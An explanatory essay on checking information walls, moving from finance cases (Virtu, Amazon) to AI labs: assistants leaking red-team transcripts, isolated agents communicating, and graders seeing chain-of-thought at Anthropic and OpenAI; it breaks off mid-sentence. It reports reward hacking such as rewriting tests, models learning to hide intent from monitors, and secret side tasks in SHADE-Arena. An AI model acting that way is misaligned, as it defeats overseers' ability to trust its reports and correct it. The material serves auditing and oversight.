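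Information can fail to travel even where nobody has built a wall. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. On a call the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the seals might not work in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA managers on the call did not tell the senior officials who had the final say on the launch about the engineers' concerns.

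In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded from archives and interviews that the managers hadn't conspired. They thought they had settled a technical question at their own level, and NASA's procedures didn't require them to report it further. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour and ordinary reporting can hide a danger without anyone intending it. For instance, NASA's reports on the boosters became shorter as they moved up through the levels of review.

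A lab that lets only high-level findings cross a wall deliberately leaves details out of its reports. Suppose a red team summarises twelve transcripts as "occasional failures in medical role play". A developer who read the transcripts might notice that all twelve failures came after a change of language, and suspect a bug that affects much more than medicine. But the red teamers don't know the code well enough to suspect it, and the developer never sees the transcripts. The lab could reduce the risk of missing such a bug by letting one trusted developer read the transcripts and barring her from choosing training data, but this would add another person who could leak.

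Secrecy may also make staff less willing to report problems. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024), in *Secrets at work*, write that organisational secrets create social divides between those who must keep them and everyone else. In an article on Slepian's work, Columbia Business School warns that some employees see even necessary secrets as a betrayal and may be less likely to speak up about problems. Leaders can reduce this resentment by explaining why they can't share something. A lab that walls off its safety tests but relies on staff to report safety problems has a practical reason to explain the wall to the people outside it.

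AI labs have begun to run into these trade-offs. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which allowed staff to discuss a project only if the company had admitted them to it. During work on the reasoning model o1, employees had to check that colleagues were in the same tent before discussing it in shared offices. One person told the newspaper that staff at first had access to either everything or nothing, and that the company later got better at giving them the parts they needed. OpenAI wanted to protect its secrets from rivals and spies, not to keep its tests clean. But the early version had the same weakness as the atomic bomb project, since an engineer outside the tent could not point out a mistake that she had already made on another model.

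### Where a checker should look first

The ranking below is based on how directly researchers have measured each route, not on how often each one leaks in an AI lab, which nobody has measured.

1. Shared managers come first, together with anyone else who works above the wall. The German banks' trades fit a leak through central risk managers, although direct tips could explain them too. In a lab, the checker should list everyone who sees both the prompts and the training plans, including members of release committees. She should then look at what they told the developers to change after each red-team report.

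2. Informal chat has support from Massa and Rehman, who found the effect largely in funds close to their lending bank. A seating plan and a list of former teammates may tell a checker more than the organisation chart. Conversations leave few records, so she will need to interview people separately and look for effects in the training data.

3. Small teams are a likely weak point because the same fund study found the pattern mostly in small fund families. Those families were also young and performed poorly, so size may not be the cause. The mechanism is easy to believe, though. In a lab with eight safety researchers, one person may write attacks in the morning and choose training data in the afternoon, and then there is no wall to test.

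4. Deadlines have only indirect support, from the research on employees who bend confidentiality rules when these clash with the rest of their work. A release date is an obvious source of such a clash. When a checker can afford to read only two weeks of messages between the teams, the last two before a release are probably the best choice.

5. Staff transfers have the weakest measured support. The German trading records identify banks and not individual traders, so they can't reveal whether a loan officer took secrets along to a new desk. Transfers are nevertheless cheap to check. A personnel list gives the date on which each person changed teams, and access logs give the protected files that they had opened by then. It makes sense to do this on the first day, despite its place at the bottom of the ranking.

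## Checking who can reach the information

An access check compares a list of the people and programs that should be able to open the protected information with a list of those that can. The first list comes from the written claim. The second takes more work to compile, because a large company rarely has one screen that shows every person and program with access. Even when the claim restricts only how the information is used, the checker can use the second list to decide whose work to examine.

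Finance firms have been checking who can reach secret information for longer than AI labs have. Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025), a law firm's advice to brokers and fund managers, recommends mapping where the secret information is held, giving each role the least access it needs, watching for odd behaviour, testing the barriers periodically and documenting exceptions. A check of an AI lab can follow much the same order.

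### Finding every copy

A red-team prompt might begin in a document. When the red teamer sends it to the model, the server logs it. If the model fails, a dashboard displays the prompt, and somebody pastes it into a chat channel. The company's search tool stores the text in its index, and a nightly backup copies everything. Each copy can have its own permissions, so locking the original folder may leave the other five copies open.

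People forget some copies of the information when asked for a list, so a checker does better to sit with a red teamer, follow one prompt through a working day and write down every system it touches. The red team can also plant a canary, a unique made-up phrase, in a test document. A week later, an administrator who can see every system searches for the phrase, and each hit is a copy that belongs on the list.

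The search will miss paraphrases, files on personal laptops and, unless the tool can read images, text in pictures. Pictures are a bigger gap than they used to be. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported that AI coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots from those firms into public code repositories. Some showed customer records and unreleased features. Probably none of the firms had listed agents' screenshots as a place to check.

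### Working out who can open each copy

A folder's sharing page usually lists the accounts added to it directly. It may omit people who belong to a group with access to the parent folder, and administrators who can open anything. The checker needs a report of effective permissions, which shows everything an account can open once group memberships, inherited rights and administrator roles are included. An administrator normally has to run this report, and the checker should watch, because it covers the administrator's own access too.

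She then matches the accounts to a current staff list that gives each person's team. The table shows what she might find at the hypothetical lab that claimed 30 red teamers and two contractors were allowed to open the folder.

| Who can open the folder | Accounts | How they have access | What the checker asks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team and contractors | 32 | On the sharing page | Do all 32 still work there? |
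| Former red teamer, now on the model team | 1 | On the sharing page, because nobody removed her | What has she opened since she moved? |
| Members of a "safety research" group | 45 | Through the parent folder | Do any of them choose training data? |
| Storage administrators | 6 | Can open any folder | Does the system log what they open? |
| Company search tool | 1 | Reads every folder to build its index | To whom does it show the results? |
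| Shared login for test equipment | 1 | On the sharing page | Who knows the password? |

The lab's claim permits 32 accounts, but 86 have access. The sharing page shows only 34 of them, so a manager who glanced at it would think the folder was nearly in order. Most of the 54 accounts that the claim doesn't permit are probably harmless. The important ones are those of any safety research group members who also choose training data, and the accounts in the last two rows, because each of those may give many people access.

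A permissions report shows only who has access on the day somebody runs it. If a red teamer gives a developer access on Monday and removes it on Thursday, Friday's report won't show it. The checker should also ask for the history of permission changes over the period the claim covers. If the system doesn't keep one, she can run the report herself on several unannounced days.

### Reading the logs

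An access log records which account opened which file and when. A computer can search the whole log for accounts on the far side of the wall, so the checker needs a sample only for the harder question of whether authorised people had a good reason to open the files. She might pick 50 openings at random and ask the person behind each one what they were doing. The formula for clean samples applies here, but only to openings that the system logged.

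The person checking the wall should first find out what each system logs. She can open a file herself, note the time, and see whether the log shows it, then repeat this for the dashboard, the backup and the search tool. Some systems log downloads but not previews, even though a developer can read a prompt in a preview.

Even a complete log records who opened a file but not whom they told about it. An authorised red teamer can open a transcript and then describe it to a developer. The US House Judiciary Committee (2021) cited press reports that Amazon managers who couldn't open data on rival sellers sometimes asked for it. If an authorised person opens a file to answer such a request, the log shows only routine access. The checker is more likely to notice these requests if she asks authorised people whom they opened the file for.

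### Trying to get in

The last step is to try to reach the prompts from several ordinary developers' accounts. The checker should include the account of someone who has been at the lab for years, because that person may have accumulated permissions from old projects. An account created for the test will have too few permissions to reveal this kind of access.

From each account, she tries direct links to the folder, the dashboards, the server logs and the backups, and searches for the canary phrase. With the lab's agreement, she might also have a developer ask a colleague for a shared password, because that is how people get in in practice. She should also try the same links from a red teamer's account, where they should work. If they fail there too, she has probably mistyped something, and the failure from the developer's account isn't evidence that the wall holds.

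One success proves that the design has a hole. A failure covers only the routes she tried, on that day.

### Virtu's shared passwords

Virtu Americas, a US broker, ran two businesses that it said it kept apart. One carried out orders for large institutional customers, usually for a commission, and the other traded with the firm's own money. If a trader in the second business saw that a big customer had been buying a share all day, he might guess that the customer would buy more the next day. He could then buy first and profit as the customer's orders pushed up the price.

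The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2023), alleged in a lawsuit against Virtu Americas that practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates could open its database of completed customer orders from about January 2018 to the beginning of April 2019. This included the firm's own traders. They could log in with either of two generic usernames and passwords, which staff widely knew and frequently shared. The data included the customer's name, the security, the price and the volume. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), the firm also kept this data in a backup database.

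The SEC alleged that Virtu answered customers' questionnaires by saying that only employees with a business need could see the information. According to *Broker-Dealer Settles SEC Charges Over Customer Information Access Failures*, Virtu also allegedly said that it had processes for reviewing system entitlements, the permissions each account has. A customer who read that answer would have thought that Virtu was already checking access.

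A permissions report alone could have made this database look well guarded, because it would have listed the two generic logins but not the people who knew the passwords. Matching accounts to a staff list would have exposed the problem, since a generic login doesn't belong to any one person. The logs would have been little help. According to the law firm Sidley, the SEC alleged that Virtu didn't know which employees were opening the database and so couldn't test for misuse. A tester could probably have found out in an afternoon whether traders could get in by sitting at a trader's desk and asking around for the password.

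Virtu Financial (2023), the parent company, said that it found the gap itself and told the SEC's staff about it during a routine examination in 2019. It also said that the period of the gap coincided with moving the business of KCG, a firm it had recently acquired, onto a single back-office database. Moving data is a common way to lose access restrictions, because engineers may open everything up while they work or copy the files without the old restrictions. Virtu did not say whether either happened, but a lab that moves its red-team transcripts to a new storage system has good reason to repeat the whole check the next day.

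According to Alston & Bird, the SEC also alleged that Virtu identified deficiencies in August 2018 and didn't fix them until April 2019. Eight months is a long time to leave a known gap open, even if nobody misused it, so a checker should ask a lab when it found and closed each past gap.

Virtu's main defence was that nobody had misused the data. It called the access "hypothetical" and said that none of the more than 30,000 documents it had given the SEC indicated improper use. The SEC did not allege misuse. The lack of evidence of misuse helps Virtu less than it seems to, because a log of shared logins can't show whether a trader or a back-office clerk opened the data. Comparing the firm's own trades with its customers' orders, much as the German bank study did, would be a much better test.

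### Why the SEC could sue without proof of misuse

The 1988 insider-trading act's rule on brokers' policies, now Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, requires the policies to be "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse of information. A broker can therefore break the rule before anyone misuses anything. The SEC also accused Virtu of misleading its customers, and that charge depended on what the firm had told them about its barriers. Sidley points out that in a 2011 case under the same section, by contrast, the SEC alleged that a firm's traders had actually used customers' information.

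The theory was fairly new. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) reports that at an August 2024 hearing, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier court decision dealt with the point. The judge let the case go ahead. In December 2025 Virtu Americas settled for $2.5 million and accepted a court order not to violate Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true, and the two sides agreed on the $2.5 million between themselves, so the amount doesn't measure any harm to customers.

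An AI lab can apply the principle without waiting for a law, by promising that developers *cannot* open the prompts. If a shared password still let them in, the promise would be false whatever was in the logs.

### Amazon's rule on seller data

Virtu told its customers that it limited access to data. Amazon allowed very wide access and relied mostly on restricting how staff could use the data. Amazon runs a marketplace where independent sellers compete with its own products, so it can see what its rivals sell and at what price. Its policy barred staff who develop Amazon's own brands from using data about individual sellers.

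In July 2019 an Amazon lawyer told Congress under oath that the company didn't use "any seller data" to compete with sellers. He narrowed this to "individual" data in the same hearing. Ten days later Amazon's general counsel wrote that the own-brand business did use sales figures combined across sellers. House Judiciary Democrats' *Chronology of Amazon's Representations and Contrary Facts* sets these statements beside the press reports that contradicted them. Amazon's changing account is a good example of why a checker should date and save each version of a claim.

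The most detailed report came from *The Wall Street Journal* in April 2020. The House Judiciary Committee (2022) summarised it in a letter to the US Justice Department. More than 20 former employees of the own-brand business told the newspaper that staff used individual sellers' data, and some called the practice common and said people discussed it openly in meetings. In one case, employees looked up a best-selling organiser for car boots. They saw its total sales, what the seller paid Amazon for marketing and shipping, and how much Amazon made on each sale. Amazon later introduced its own organisers.

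That seller accounted for 99.95% of sales in its category. Since this was less than 100%, Amazon treated the category's figures as aggregate data, which its own-brand staff could use. If the category had sales of $1,000,000 a year, the aggregate figure would have overstated that seller's sales by $500.

Amazon investigated and told the committee in October 2020 that its records of data queries for two products in the newspaper's report showed queries by one former employee, who had "pulled and analyzed only aggregate data" in compliance with the policy. This could be accurate even if the employee learned almost exactly what one seller had sold, because a person reviewing the log can only apply the rule's definition of aggregate data, which may count data as aggregate even when one seller made 99.95% of the sales.

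The committee never saw the query records. According to its letter, Amazon's lawyers later said that internal investigations had found no evidence of employees *regularly and intentionally* misusing seller data, which doesn't rule out occasional or careless misuse. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, had already testified in July 2020 that he couldn't guarantee that nobody had ever violated the policy. The committee asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon had obstructed Congress. The letter is one side's accusation, though it quotes Amazon's replies at length.

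### The audit figure and the European decision

In April 2021, *Politico* reported on an internal Amazon audit from 2015. According to the article, as quoted in the committee's letter, the audit warned senior leaders that 4,700 people working on Amazon's own sales had unauthorised access to sensitive seller data. It identified one case of an employee using this access to improve sales. A former security employee told *Politico* that problems with the tool people used to get access lasted until at least 2018. Amazon refused to give the committee its internal audits, so the figure of 4,700 is second-hand.

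An auditor can count everyone who has access by running a report, but will find misuse only where somebody looks for it. These numbers therefore don't show that there was only one misuse among the 4,700 people. One former employee told the committee's staff, "There's a rule, but there's nobody enforcing or spot-checking." Amazon said that it trained its staff on the policy and audited compliance.

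IAPP's *Tech company's ex-employees make claims of insufficient data security practices* (2021) summarises a *Politico* article in which former security staff said that Amazon didn't have a good understanding of what data it held, where it was or who could access it. An Amazon spokesman called the claims inaccurate, unsubstantiated and dated. If the former staff were right, Amazon would have had trouble with the first step of an access check.

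*Cases AT.40462* (2022), a primary document from the European Commission, supports the broad point about access but not the figure of 4,700. The Commission wrote that every employee in Amazon's retail and marketplace business "technically has access" to the central system holding data on individual sellers, regardless of the policy.

The Commission was even more interested in Amazon's software. Automated tools made nearly all of the retail business's decisions about what to sell, what to charge and how much to stock, and sellers' data flowed directly into some of these tools. A checker who interviewed all 4,700 people in the audit could have missed this software, the largest user of the information. A promise that "our staff don't use it" has the same gap, because it doesn't cover software.

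Amazon disagreed with the Commission's preliminary conclusions but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in December 2022. Amazon's retail business may not use sellers' nonpublic data to compete with them, whether through employees or automated systems. The ban covers aggregated and anonymised data as well as individual records, so the 99.95% argument no longer applies.

Some commenters on Amazon's first draft wanted access controls or technical separation of the data, in addition to a promise not to use it. The Commission settled for monitoring. Amazon has to set up technical or manual controls to audit the retail side's access, and an independent trustee oversees the arrangement. The data commitment lasts five and a half years, until about the middle of 2028. Breaking it would cost Amazon 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of the breach. The Commission closed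 the case without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority accepted similar commitments a year later, also without a finding of infringement. The CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023) lists the decisions for which Amazon may not use sellers' data: adding products, choosing and negotiating with suppliers, starting and stopping purchases, planning stock and setting prices. Such a list makes a limit on use easier to check, because the checker can trace what went into each decision. An AI lab could write a similar list for red-team transcripts. It might bar developers from using them to choose training data, change the reward code or decide when to stop training.

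### Assistants and agents

Unlike Amazon's pricing software, which had a fixed job, an AI assistant takes requests from whoever is typing. An agent, which is a model that can use tools to carry out a task in many steps, may also open files, run searches and send messages. If the assistant or agent has broader permissions than the person using it, it can fetch information that the person couldn't. Computer scientists have long called this the confused deputy problem, after a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

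Suppose a lab gives its internal assistant an account that can read every folder, so that it can answer questions about anything. A developer who can't open the red team's folder asks the assistant which role-play attacks still work on the model. The assistant finds the transcripts, summarises them and includes two examples. The developer hasn't broken into anything and may not know where the answer came from. The folder's log shows only that the assistant opened some files, as it does thousands of times a day.

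Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, warns that agents can operate with legitimate credentials, which makes this kind of leak hard to spot. Staff can also create the problem by building agents without asking anyone. Tilo (2026), in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*, describes this happening in ordinary companies. In an AI lab, a manager's home-made agent with access to personnel files might find out who made a safety report.

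A lab would be unwise to count on the model to recognise confidential material and withhold it as part of the wall. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports a test by Cyberhaven, a data security company, in which agents running on five AI models disclosed confidential information in 87% of simulated business tasks. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and its tasks involved publishing information outside the company, so the figure is not an estimate of how often an agent would leak information across a wall inside a lab.

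METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. A checker should therefore test whether agents on opposite sides of a wall can exchange information, even if the lab designed the system to prevent it.

The safest design gives an assistant only the permissions of the person who is asking. In a channel that includes both red teamers and developers, it should use only the permissions that everybody in the channel has, since they can all read the answer. The search index also needs to follow current permissions. If the tool copied a transcript into the index in March and the lab restricted the original in April, the assistant may still be able to quote from the copy.

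An agent's memory can also carry information across the wall. An agent that helps the red team in the morning and the model team in the afternoon is like an engineer who changes teams, so Brewer and Nash's rule about what a person has already read also applies to it. But unlike with an engineer, the lab can clear the agent's memory by deleting its notes and starting a new session.

To test an assistant, the checker goes back to the ordinary developer's account and asks for the canary document, first by name and then indirectly. She might ask for "recent examples of the model failing", or request a report that would benefit from including the prompts. One refusal proves little, because a model can answer the same request differently. If the protected text appears in none of 300 separate sessions, the rule for clean samples gives an upper bound of about 1% on the leak rate for that request.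 A different wording could produce more leaks, as could the same wording after the lab updates the model, so she should repeat the test after each update.

For each request, the lab's logs should record who asked, which files the agent opened and what it answered. The checker can then read what the agent told the developer, which she can't do when two colleagues talk in person. The logs will contain red-team prompts, so she has to add the logs to her list of copies.

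## Checking that graders do not see a model's reasoning

During reinforcement learning, software passes text from the model to a grader millions of times without anyone opening a folder or typing a password. A checker therefore can't tell from a list of permissions whether the grader sees the model's chain of thought, and has to follow the data from the program that records the reasoning to the one that sets the reward. Failures of the wall between graders and reasoning are the best documented of any inside AI labs, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of their own.

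### What a grader can teach a model to hide

The reasoning is useful mainly because it often reveals misbehavior. For example, a model rewarded for making a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests so that any program passes. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that GPT-4o, with only a simple prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking when it could read the reasoning of a more advanced model in training. It did much better than a monitor that saw only that model's actions and outputs.

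Suppose the model cheats in 100 episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task) and writes down its plan in 60 of them. A grader that reads the reasoning gives those 60 a low score. The other 40 still earn the full reward, so training favours cheating without writing down the plan. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that OpenAI observed this in practice when its models, under enough pressure of this kind, learned to hide their intent and went on reward hacking.

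When graders see a model's reasoning, training probably removes some parts of it more easily than others. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expects such training to mostly change reasoning that the model doesn't need to write out, and to do less to teach it complicated thinking without writing it down. A model that has to work through a long plan may still write out the steps, but it could easily leave out a passing remark about wanting more power, which might have been the only warning.

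### Anthropic's leaks

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) amended its system card (a report on abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. Four months later, in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science, engineering and maths problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

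In some cases the reward code included preference models, which learn from people's choices between answers. If a preference model receives the reasoning, it may well lower the score because of an alarming sentence, whereas a program that only runs tests will probably ignore the reasoning.

Anthropic disclosed a second exception to its rule. Some of the example answers it used earlier in training came from previous models, and the filters that selected them had access to the reasoning. This involved no reinforcement learning grader, so a checker who looked only at graders would have missed it.

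Redwood Research describes an earlier error in Opus 4.6 that exposed the model's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed that leak but missed the larger one in the same model, so finding one fault was poor evidence that it had found them all. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clearing the matter up. A checker couldn't have called the Opus 4 case a leak, because there was no settled rule against it.

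In August, Anthropic published new estimates of leakage in its *Risk Report* (2026), which thezvi quotes in the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. These are lower bounds. Several times, Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost every source of leakage, then found more on further analysis.

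The drop from 8% to 5.1% for Mythos Preview isn't necessarily a correction by Anthropic, because the August figures count leaked episodes "that were trained on" and may leave out leaked episodes that Anthropic discarded before training. The figure for Opus 4.6 corrects a later claim by Redwood Research that all three models in the April disclosure had an exposure rate of 8%. Anthropic had given the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

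Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's own report, so it isn't an independent measurement of how much reasoning leaked.

### What 100 episodes would have caught

Redwood Research suggests reading the exact text that the grader received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. This check would probably have found the 8% leak, because the chance of finding at least one leaked episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98%. Even 36 episodes would have given a 95% chance.

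The table applies the same formula to each disclosed leak. It treats Anthropic's August estimates as exact, though the true shares may be higher.

| Leak | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
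| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | at least 30,000 |

The person reading the 100 episodes has to know that reasoning in the grader's input is a fault. Otherwise she may see it, assume that somebody wanted it there, and check only whether the scores look sensible. Redwood thinks this kind of miscommunication may have contributed to Anthropic's problem, though it calls its account of what happened inside the company wild speculation.

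The person checking also needs to read what the grader received. A design document may show the software removing the reasoning before grading, and the engineer who wrote it may believe that it does, even if the reasoning still reaches the grader.

Redwood estimates that it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the leak in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that caught most faulty tasks before training. Even if both guesses are several times too low, the work is small compared with training a frontier model.

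### One episode from each environment

Random sampling is the wrong method for finding small leaks, which is partly why the last row of the table makes them look almost impossible to detect. Labs train models on many environments, each consisting of a type of task and the code that runs and scores it. Redwood Research suspects that many groups at Anthropic wrote environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for ensuring that none of them exposed the reasoning. If so, a mistake by one group could have exposed it in every episode of that group's environment but in no other environment.

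Suppose a lab has 1,000 environments, and one of them, which supplies 0.01% of the episodes, always sends the reasoning to the grader. A checker who samples episodes at random needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding the fault. Checking one episode from each environment takes only 1,000 episodes and is certain to find it.

She loses most of that advantage if the fault appears only some of the time. An environment might expose the reasoning only when the model runs out of time, say in 10% of its episodes. To have a 95% chance of catching this, she needs 29 episodes from the faulty environment. She doesn't know which one it is, so she has to take 29 from each, or 29,000 in all. She could check fewer episodes by choosing unusual ones, such as those with a timeout, a crash or a second attempt, because these often run through poorly tested code.

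Engineers also edit environments during training, so a clean result from March may not apply to the code running in April. The checker should take a new episode after each change to the code that prepares the grader's input. Redwood recommends extra checks on the parts of training that influence the model most. The earlier Opus 4.6 error is a good reason to include the final days of a run, even if they contain few episodes.

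The auditor should take the list of environments from the training records. If she asks each team for its list instead, she may miss environments whose authors have left, and those are unlikely to have had much maintenance since.

Sampling by environment gives a misleading overall leak rate unless she weights each environment by the number of episodes it supplied. In the example, one of the 1,000 episodes contains a leak, so the unweighted rate is 0.1%, ten times the true figure.

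The lab usually has both the reasoning and the grader's input. If it kept both for every episode in a run, a program can search each input for passages copied exactly from that episode's reasoning, so this check doesn't require sampling. The program will miss summaries and paraphrases, as well as numbers that another program calculated from the reasoning, such as a rating of how honest it sounded.

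### Changing the reasoning and nothing else

A swap test can catch those cases because it looks for an effect on the reward, so the checker doesn't have to recognise the leaked text. Redwood Research recommends sampling episodes at random, altering only the reasoning in each, and seeing whether the reward changes. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary for software engineers on the August report, recommends the same check.

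The model's reasoning normally affects its reward legitimately, by helping it reach a better answer. In noninterference terms, the answer is information that is allowed to cross the wall, so the checker has to keep the answer the same while varying the reasoning.

To run the test, she copies a finished episode and changes only the reasoning in the copy. She then sends both versions through the software that the lab used in training. She has to make the change before that software is supposed to remove the reasoning. If she makes it afterwards, or pastes the answer straight into the grader, she has removed the reasoning herself, and the test will pass even if the lab's software is broken.

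The replacement text should be something a grader would react to if it saw it. In one version the model might write that it faked the results because nobody will check, and in the other that it checked them twice. Swapping one dull paragraph for another could miss a grader that responds only to confessions. Deleting the reasoning is risky because some programs crash when a field is empty, and the checker may mistake the crash for a leak.

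If the grader is a program that always gives the same score to the same input, a single reward that changes when only the reasoning changes proves a leak. A grader that is itself a language model may give the same answer 7 out of 10 once and 8 the next time, so the checker has to score each version many times and compare the averages. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the reasoning shifts the average by 0.1. The checker then needs about 2,600 scores for each version to have a 95% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a shift of 0.01 takes about 260,000, because a shift one-tenth the size requires 100 times as many scores.

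A grader can also receive the reasoning and ignore it. The swap test will then find nothing, even though the lab has broken a promise that graders never see the reasoning. A canary in the reasoning would reveal this if the checker searches everything the grader receives. The search will miss a summary that omits the canary, so it makes sense to run both tests.

Neither test helps when a model reasons in its answer, which the grader is supposed to read. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's models sometimes do this. Training then still affects the model's written reasoning, even though the wall is intact. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. He thinks Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but doesn't think the accidental leaks are the main cause.

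### Alarms and fixes

According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, Anthropic is now hiding the model's reasoning from graders by default and adding tripwires. The default keeps the reasoning hidden even if an engineer forgets about the problem, whereas before she might have had to remember to remove it. A tripwire is an automatic alarm that could, for example, stop a training job when reasoning appears in the grader's input.

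Webull, an investment platform, reports that the new controls aim to bring leakage below 0.1% of episodes. That would be a large improvement on 2.7%, but the target is much weaker than a rule against training on the reasoning. It would allow almost 10,000 leaked episodes in a run of ten million. The earlier Opus 4.6 error would have met the target, since its leakage was well below 0.1%.

Alarms can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's software for detecting dangerous biological requests didn't run on a system that collected contractors' feedback on models. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* explains that someone had used a setting meant for internal testing, which turned off both the blocking and the records that would have shown a problem. The system handled 133 million conversations with about 50,000 people. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations and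 found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

The commentary recommends testing each alarm with a known violation from time to time. For this wall, a lab could run one fake episode a day in which it deliberately leaves the reasoning in the grader's input. If the tripwire doesn't go off, the lab learns of the fault within a day. The lab has to keep the fake episodes out of the actual training, or the test will itself cause a small leak.

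### Whether a leak changed the model

Once a lab has found a leak, it needs to know how the leak affected the model. In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had somewhat affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When writing long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. The increase is hard to interpret because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, which alone could have made it better at hiding things. On another secret-task test, it did slightly better or slightly worse than the older model, depending on the setting.

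By August, Anthropic had become more pessimistic. On thezvi's reading of the risk report, the company believes the leak substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the chain of thought, and sees the effect in SHADE-Arena. It found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful to what the model was doing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* adds that Mythos Preview had the highest leak rate and noticeably more success at concealment. That fits the theory, but it isn't strong evidence because there are only a handful of models and they differ in many other ways.

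Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model's performance didn't suffer. This is a good test for secret codes, because paraphrasing should destroy any code hidden in the model's choice of words. But it can't detect reasoning that the model has stopped writing down.

A reader's comment on Redwood Research's article points towards a better comparison. The leak affected office work and screen-based tasks but apparently not software engineering, so researchers could test whether Mythos Preview controls its reasoning better in the affected areas than in software engineering. They could run the same test on a model that had no leak to allow for ordinary differences between the subjects. The German bank study used a similar comparison. A gap that remained would be fairly convincing evidence of damage, but finding none would be less informative,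 because a habit that a model learns in office work can spread to everything else it does.

### OpenAI's investigation

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it also praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in protecting its models' reasoning. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when graders had seen a model's reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found that some of its graders had seen it too. Redwood had based its praise partly on how openly OpenAI's models described their bad intentions, but that openness turned out to be a poor guide to whether the wall was intact.

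Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a draft that OpenAI shared on the effects of accidentally showing graders models' reasoning during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI argued, based on two main pieces of evidence, that the leak was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

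OpenAI first compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders without access did when their prompts differed slightly. This resembles a swap test, except that OpenAI changed the grader's access to the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

OpenAI then checked the models using a monitorability score, which measures how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. For a smaller case, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found the score unaffected. Rerunning is the most direct way to measure the damage, because the lab can compare two versions of the same model, but OpenAI didn't do it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

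Even a rerun can miss bad habits inherited from earlier models. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which may pass on bad habits in their reasoning. If both versions start from the same old outputs, they will share any such habits, and the comparison will show no difference. Similarly, Anthropic has said that the chain of earlier models whose transcripts it used for Mythos Preview goes back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

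### Effects too small to measure

Redwood considered OpenAI's results moderately strong evidence against serious damage, because they rule out a large and obvious effect. They don't rule out a small one, since graders can disagree for other reasons. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ. If seeing the reasoning changed a further 1% of scores, OpenAI's comparison probably wouldn't have detected it.

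Small effects matter because reinforcement learning repeats them so many times. Redwood imagines that the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scores, and that the grader lowers the reward only in those. The share of all episodes in which this happens is

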